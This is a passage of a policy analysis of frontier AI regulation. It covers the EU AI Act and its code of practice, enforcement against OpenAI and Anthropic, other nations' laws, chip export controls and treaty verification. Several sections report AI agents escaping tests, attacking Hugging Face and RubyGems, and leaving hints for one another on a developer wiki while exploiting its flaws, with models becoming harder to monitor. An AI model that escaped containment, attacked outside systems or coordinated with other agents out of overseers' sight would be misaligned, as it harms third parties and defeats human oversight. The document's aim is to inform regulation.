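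If neither side can pass its version, state law stays in force. New York's act takes effect in January, and Illinois's audits begin a year later. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and several could pass frontier laws. Delay therefore weakens those who want federal law to replace state law, unless courts strike the state laws down. It also hurts those who want a federal minimum, because no state has the federal government's access to classified intelligence, and the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would remain a proposal.

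## How the European Union combines binding law with a voluntary code

The European Union already has one law and one regulator for frontier AI across its 27 member states, while Congress is still arguing over who should regulate it. The AI Act places broad duties on companies that develop the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how to meet them. Each company still writes its own safety framework, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide that it is not good enough.

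### What the Act requires

The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes two ways a model can enter this category under Article 51. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission may also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

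The Commission's power to designate models partly solves the problem of compute thresholds becoming outdated. If a company distils a dangerous model into a small one, the Commission can still bring the small model under the law. It can also raise or lower the threshold, whereas officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The Act has no revenue test, so it can reach much smaller companies than the American laws do. If a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024, a run of 10^25 would have cost roughly $7 million, which many startups could afford. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, but the Commission decides.

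Suppose a lab plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the run will cross the threshold, which may be long before training ends. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the lab is outside the EU, Article 54 makes it appoint a representative there. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties that apply only to models with systemic risk:

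- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the regulator "without undue delay", with possible remedies;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

CSIS notes that the EU's definition of "systemic risk" covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, as well as the catastrophes in American law. But Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much or how bad an incident must be before a company must report it.

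### How the code turns these duties into a framework

The code fills in many of those details. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs describe it as one way to comply with part of the Act.

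| Duty in Article 55 | What a company that signs the code agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test for four named risks (biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation) and look for others; normally bring in independent evaluators |
| Assess and mitigate risks | Write a framework with risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
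| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protect the model | Set a security goal and defend the weights against outside attackers and insiders |

The lab in the example would have four weeks from its notification to finish its framework. By the time it released the model, it would normally have to give a report on that model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report would contain the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for finding the risk acceptable. If the model was among the lab's most capable, the lab would then update the report at least every six months.

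The code's promise to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable resembles the pledge that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026. Anthropic had signed the code the previous summer, so it still has a commitment of this kind in Europe. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and these determine how strict the commitment is. The state laws have the same weakness, but the AI Office can challenge a company's criteria, while California's attorney general has no clear power to do so.

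Independent evaluation has a less certain legal basis. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require it, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI, called the use of external experts an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified people. A company that has not signed the code could therefore argue that it may do all its testing in-house.

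The code gives a company two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. The code fits this case much better than the American state laws do, because a cyberattack does not have to cause deaths or $1 billion in damage to be reportable.

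### Signing in full, in part or not at all

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Most of the others are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters little for them.

Signing the code gives a company a known way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not prove compliance. Only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption that a company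 meets its duties, and companies can rely on the code until one exists.

Meta refused to sign the code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes Meta's view that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and reports its complaint that the code restricts innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. Meta must still comply with Article 55 by showing "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. Commission guidance suggests that a company compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, so the code influences even a company that rejects it.

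xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. That is a surprising choice, because the chapter requires the very procedure that xAI's published framework lacks, one that links test results to decisions about release. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document than the one it published.

Outsiders can't check whether companies comply with the code, because signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the regulator and have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps reduce risk. Mistral signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026. Compared with California's law, the EU's gives officials more information and the public less.

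### The first four months of enforcement

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) describes its new powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict access to it, require a company to reduce a risk, and order the company to withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

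The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if an answer is inadequate, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

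OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it asked both for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

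The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined any company over these incidents.

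#### Incidents the regulator read about in the press

Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Reporting has worked unevenly. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for programmers. Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the Commission had confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report on the incident. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may be able to argue that it had nothing to report.

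OpenAI did file a report on another incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, its agents left results and hints for one another on DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) cites four researchers who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit flaws in the site. Nobody was hurt, and the American state laws might not have required a report. But the Commission would not disclose when OpenAI's report arrived, so the report may have come too late to serve as a warning.

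#### Enough staff to check the answers

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The whole AI Office has about 125.

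The office has outside help. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a tool for whistleblowers. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Expertise is of little use to regulators without access to the model. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control directive, and that an EU official admitted the same could happen again. European law can require a company to cooperate, but an American company is unlikely to break American law to do so.

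### Can the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act's definition of a general-purpose model covers unreleased models. The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act never applied before release.

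The Commission has given conflicting accounts of when the duties apply. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who ruled out applying the rules during testing, unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Under the official's reading, the rules would apply too late to prevent a model from escaping during testing.

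Four members of the European Parliament think the Act does not cover research and testing, and want that changed. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the parliament's negotiations on the Act, so his reading carries some weight, though that reading also supports his case for new rules. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is a product law built around placing things on the market, so it is unclear how far it applies to unreleased models.

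Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument follows the wording of Article 55 more closely and would not depend on when the agents escaped. It should work best for a model the company later sells, and looks weakest for one like GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI shelved it and could say it was never placed on any market.

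Even if the Commission wins, it can't use its strongest remedy, a recall, on a model that the company never released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider could also shut down the model and use another. He suggests that regulators might require limits on internet access until the company has fixed the problem, which would address the cause of the break-ins.

### What changed in the companies' conduct

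OpenAI's documents give the clearest comparison of a company's framework before and after the code. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated three months before the code came out, does not track manipulation or loss of control, but its later Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for both.

The European code very probably led OpenAI to add its tier for manipulation, a risk the company had previously chosen to leave out. Manipulation is one of the code's four named risks, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. The tier for loss of control could have come from either law. The existence of a written tier for manipulation does not show how thoroughly OpenAI tests for it.

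Anthropic also separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later, its legal obligations did not change. One advantage of having both kinds of document is that a company can revise its own promises without lowering the legal minimum.

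There is less evidence that the code made anyone's tests safer. Both companies signed it in 2025, but their models still broke into real systems between April and July 2026. Enforcement had not yet begun, so the breaches are weak evidence of what the threat of a fine can do. OpenAI tightened its rules in August, but it had just attacked another company by accident and American officials were watching closely, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the EU.

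### Do EU rules become the world's rules?

Anu Bradford, a law professor, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread outside the EU. Companies may follow the rules everywhere because making separate products for different markets costs more, and other governments may then copy the rules.

The first half of the theory fits frontier AI fairly well because a lab is unlikely to train a separate model for each place, which is also why California's law can protect people in Texas. But a lab can release a model later in the EU or not release it there at all. The confidential reports that the code requires would not help an American regulator unless the company or the Commission shared them.

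It is harder to establish that other governments copied Europe. The code and the American state bills share the core measures that companies had already accepted at Seoul in 2024, so Europe and the states may both have borrowed from the companies. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". The states did not adopt the most distinctively European features, such as the 10^25 threshold, the attention to rights and the power to recall a model.

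The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) finds the EU's product-safety approach in the laws of South Korea and Vietnam and in proposed laws in Canada and Brazil. The resemblance is consistent with European influence but doesn't prove it.

### Slow, vague or costly

The criticism that the EU is slow has merit. It agreed the Act in 2024 and began to enforce these duties two years later. By early December 2026 it had opened no formal proceedings over an attack in July, while OpenAI had announced stricter rules within five weeks. Investigating a company fairly takes time, but the Commission could have had more staff and its own test facilities ready by August. The later delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI in hiring, did not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

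Some of the vagueness is deliberate. The Act requires "state of the art" tests but doesn't prescribe particular ones, so experts can revise the code as the science improves without a change to the law. The vagueness also creates uncertainty about when a duty applies. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a clear threshold for incidents and one consistent position on testing.

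The cost of compliance is hard to judge. A frontier lab that already writes a framework has to do some extra testing and a lot of reporting, and the code lets it use much the same document in Europe and California. The burden would be heavier for a small company that has little revenue but trains a model using more than 10^25 operations. Google can easily afford to comply and signed the code, but expressed concern about the effect of the EU's rules on innovation. An unpredictable regulator or a delayed launch might cost a company of that size far more than the paperwork.

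### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets other criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the science ministry. The law combines the American threshold with duties closer to Europe's. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too small to be a large developer's reason for complying, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

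China controls the release of models more directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is close to a licence, but the assessment deals largely with the content a model may produce, including on politics, and is not built around catastrophic risk. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not have covered an escape from an internal test. A government framework from 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

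Britain, unlike the EU, relies on voluntary testing. In July 2024 its new government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a frontier bill. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with the companies, which have given it early access to important models. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, nearly three times as many people as the EU's evaluation unit had when enforcement began. Britain has therefore built up expertise without a statute, but the institute cannot require companies to give it access or block a release after a bad result.

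## What national laws cannot do without other countries

Even if the United States, the EU and China each had a good frontier AI law, a developer could move its work to a country without one, and a model, or a stolen copy of it, could cross a border. The governments could also race each other much as companies do.

### Moving the work abroad

A lab that moves its training runs from California to Malaysia must still follow the laws of the places where it sells. Most large labs could not give up their European customers, for example, so they would have to comply with the EU's AI Act. But the threat of losing market access gives a government little power over a lab that sells nothing in its country, such as one funded by a foreign state. Courts also seldom enforce another country's fines, so a lab with no assets in Europe could ignore a fine from the EU.

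Export controls reach further because American rules follow American chips abroad, but these controls have had gaps. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best AI chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. The Commerce Department now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but it did not write a rule expressly against them until November 2026.

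Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that linked data centres count as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performs a quadrillion operations a second, 750 chips would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

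The rule should therefore make it hard to train a frontier model on rented American chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with a terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so 750 H100s could run more than 40 copies at once.

American labs that want to leave face fewer obstacles. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they report every month. On 20 November President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He was arguing for construction at home rather than safety, but a ban would keep more training within reach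 of American inspectors.

### Models that cross borders

A terabyte of model weights takes a little over two hours to send over a gigabit connection. A national law can require strong security to prevent theft. After a theft, it can punish a thief within the country's reach and ban products built on the stolen model, but it cannot retrieve the copies.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, it may have fuller access to some frontier models than the US government. He wants Congress to make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models.

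A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If a Chinese lab did this with a model that was dangerously good at hacking, Congress could forbid American websites to host it, but people could still download it from servers in other countries. Only China could have prevented the release. The US export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. It would not have worked on a model that anyone could download.

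AI agents can do harm abroad even if the model's weights stay in their home country, as happened in Australia's Medicare breach. Australia could outlaw such break-ins, but it would still depend on an American company or the American government to report any that nobody in Australia had noticed.

### A fine on only one side of the border

In the earlier example of two labs, fining only lab A makes A keep its promise while B skips the tests, so A ends up with 2 and B with 8. If B is in another country, A's government cannot fine B and may stop fining A, so the competition that weakened the companies' promises would weaken the law too.

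How strong this pressure is depends on what the law requires.

| Duty | What a lab loses if its foreign rival has no such duty | What the lab's own country still gains |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | Some staff time, and perhaps its reputation | A warning, whatever the rival does |
| Protect the weights | Money, and some convenience for researchers | Most of the benefit, since the rival may be the thief |
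| Test before release | Days or weeks, if the tests hold up the release | Knowledge of its own labs' models only |
| Delay a release | Customers and part of its lead | Less and less as the rival catches up |

A country can sensibly adopt the first two duties even if no other country does. A long delay is much harder to justify, because the public might soon face a similar danger from the rival's model. The delay could still be worthwhile if the home lab is well ahead and uses the time to fix a known weakness.

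Laws for companies also tend to leave out the government's own projects. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes. Two countries could hold their companies to strict rules and still race to build the same abilities for their armed forces.

### Four kinds of coordination

| Form | Whom it binds | How anyone checks it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
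| Shared technical standards | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts them | Auditors and government testers | National institutes run joint tests, but governments share no danger thresholds |
| Mutual recognition of audits and incident reports | The regulators that agree to it | Each regulator reviews the other's system | No known agreement for frontier models |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it, and companies through national law | Reports to a conference of members, which cannot impose penalties | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force |
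| Treaty limiting dangerous development | Governments, which must then restrain their developers | Inspections, chip records and intelligence | Proposals only |

Governments already agree on the broad outline of a standard. CSIS says this is partly because the same researchers, companies and campaign groups worked on the American and European texts at about the same time. But a shared requirement to assess risk does not make two assessments comparable. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how a company should organise its AI management but does not define how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

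A network of national AI institutes is working on the measurements. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, founded it in 2024, and it has since dropped "safety" from its name. In its joint exercises, institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare results, which can show whether differences in scores come from the model or the tester. The network cannot make a company hand over a model, and China was not a founding member.

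The United Nations includes China. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel can give governments a common account of the evidence, but neither body can bind countries or developers. CSIS reports that the separate series of AI summits has shifted its focus to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

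#### Accepting another country's audit

Mutual recognition would let a developer file one report that several regulators would accept. SB 53 allows a domestic version, in which California's emergency office may let developers meet the act's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. The act has no similar provision for foreign rules.

Mutual recognition works only if both laws require the same thing. Suppose an AI agent steals records from a clinic and causes $10 million in damage, but hurts nobody. The EU's code would probably require a company that signed it to report the theft, while the American state laws might not. If they don't, American officials could accept the European report but would have no American report to offer in return.

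Audits have a similar problem. A European regulator could use an Illinois audit as evidence that a company followed its framework, but would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The EU and the United States began to accept each other's inspections of drug factories in 2017, and American officials took until 2019 to finish reviewing the inspectorates of every EU country. Regulators had by then inspected drug factories for decades, whereas frontier AI auditors are only starting. Incident reports are a better place to begin, because regulators could agree on a common form and deadline without first trusting each other's auditors.

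#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not set a compute threshold or require tests of whether AI models can help people make weapons.

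It also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Research is covered if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escaped from a test and read hospital records might meet that condition, though each country would have to decide how to apply it.

Members of the Council of Europe's AI convention may choose how to cover private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces their declarations so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The convention therefore adds little to existing law for a developer in Europe.

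The database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more countries ratified in mid-December, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027 because of its waiting period.

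Portfolio cites Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who considers the convention "expressive hard law", binding in form but so far mainly a signal of support. Signatories must already avoid defeating its purpose. Once it is in force, a Conference of the Parties would interpret it and monitor how members carry it out, but could not punish them.

American ratification looks very unlikely. It would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and a willing president, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

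### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump has been more open to dealing with China directly. In November 2023, the United States and China first agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their diplomats met in Geneva the following May. No official dialogue followed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing, and wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition.

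Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. At their September summit in Washington, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

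The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Neither outlet describes a separate meeting of technical experts, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November went beyond the presidents' talks. The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

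The incident channel may be the most useful part. Neither side would give up any of its lead by using it, and a prompt warning could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But a government can only pass on what it knows, so unless companies have to report events like the Medicare breach, the US government could often have nothing to pass on. The channel also would not help third countries such as Australia unless they had one too.

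### What an inspector could confirm

Proposals for a treaty, such as the last step of Amodei's plan, go much further than the dialogue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips to detect violations.

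Chips are the easiest part to check, because they are physical and only a few companies can make the best ones. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, so satellites can usually find it. But from above, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same as one serving customers.

Such a site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% of full speed, which is typical of real training. Inspectors would have to watch closely, because one who came twice a year could miss the whole run.

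Smaller sites are much harder to find. A thousand chips would need over three years at full speed for the same run, but they draw only about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could use. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the slower of the estimates given earlier, then in two years those chips could train an equally capable model in about four months. A treaty would have to lower its limits regularly or risk missing such a run.

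Some promises are nearly impossible to verify at present. Inspectors can test a model they receive, but they cannot rule out that the lab has a better one, a hidden copy of the weights or a secret improvement in training methods. Researchers have proposed chips that would securely record what they compute, but no treaty could yet rely on such records across the world's existing stock of chips. The promise about military decisions is no easier to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, or how much human involvement is enough. It is unclear, for example, whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is sufficiently involved.

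Older arms treaties show why inspection matters and how it can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after joining. Nuclear inspectors visited Iraq before 1991, but they concentrated on the sites Iraq declared and missed much of its weapons work elsewhere. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

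### Law first or agreement first

The argument for passing a national law first is that a country can offer others only what it can enforce. Trump can promise Xi guardrails, but no American statute clearly lets him halt a lab's training run because the model is dangerous, a power the FRONTIER Act would provide in emergencies. If the United States had a working system of registration, incident reports and inspection, its negotiators could also show it to other countries and learn from it what to ask of China.

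The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals internationally. The protocol also limited trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could similarly deny advanced chips to non-members. But safer substitutes for the chemicals existed or were being developed, whereas a lab that gives up a more capable model may have nothing comparable to sell.

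Wiblin argues that stronger export controls and a crackdown on chip smuggling would improve America's position if it ever wanted a treaty with China. They might also make China less willing to talk. Washington announced its November rule days before the Shenzhen summit, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Asia Times (2026) describes a Chinese consensus that more curbs will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. If that happens, the controls will give America less leverage in a negotiation every year.

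Those who want an international agreement before a national law argue that a country that restrains itself alone lets its rival take the lead and gives up its best bargaining chip. China would have little reason to make concessions in return for an American pause that American law already required. Political precedent also supports seeking an agreement first. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also bind developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

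This is a strong objection to a long unilateral pause, but it hardly applies to incident reports, security or the power to inspect, which would reduce the lead only slightly and which any treaty would need. Congress could pass those measures now. It could also authorise a longer slowdown, to begin only once officials find that the main foreign rivals are under a similar, verifiable limit. The power to stop an imminently dangerous model should not depend on that finding, because the model's own country might be the first to suffer.
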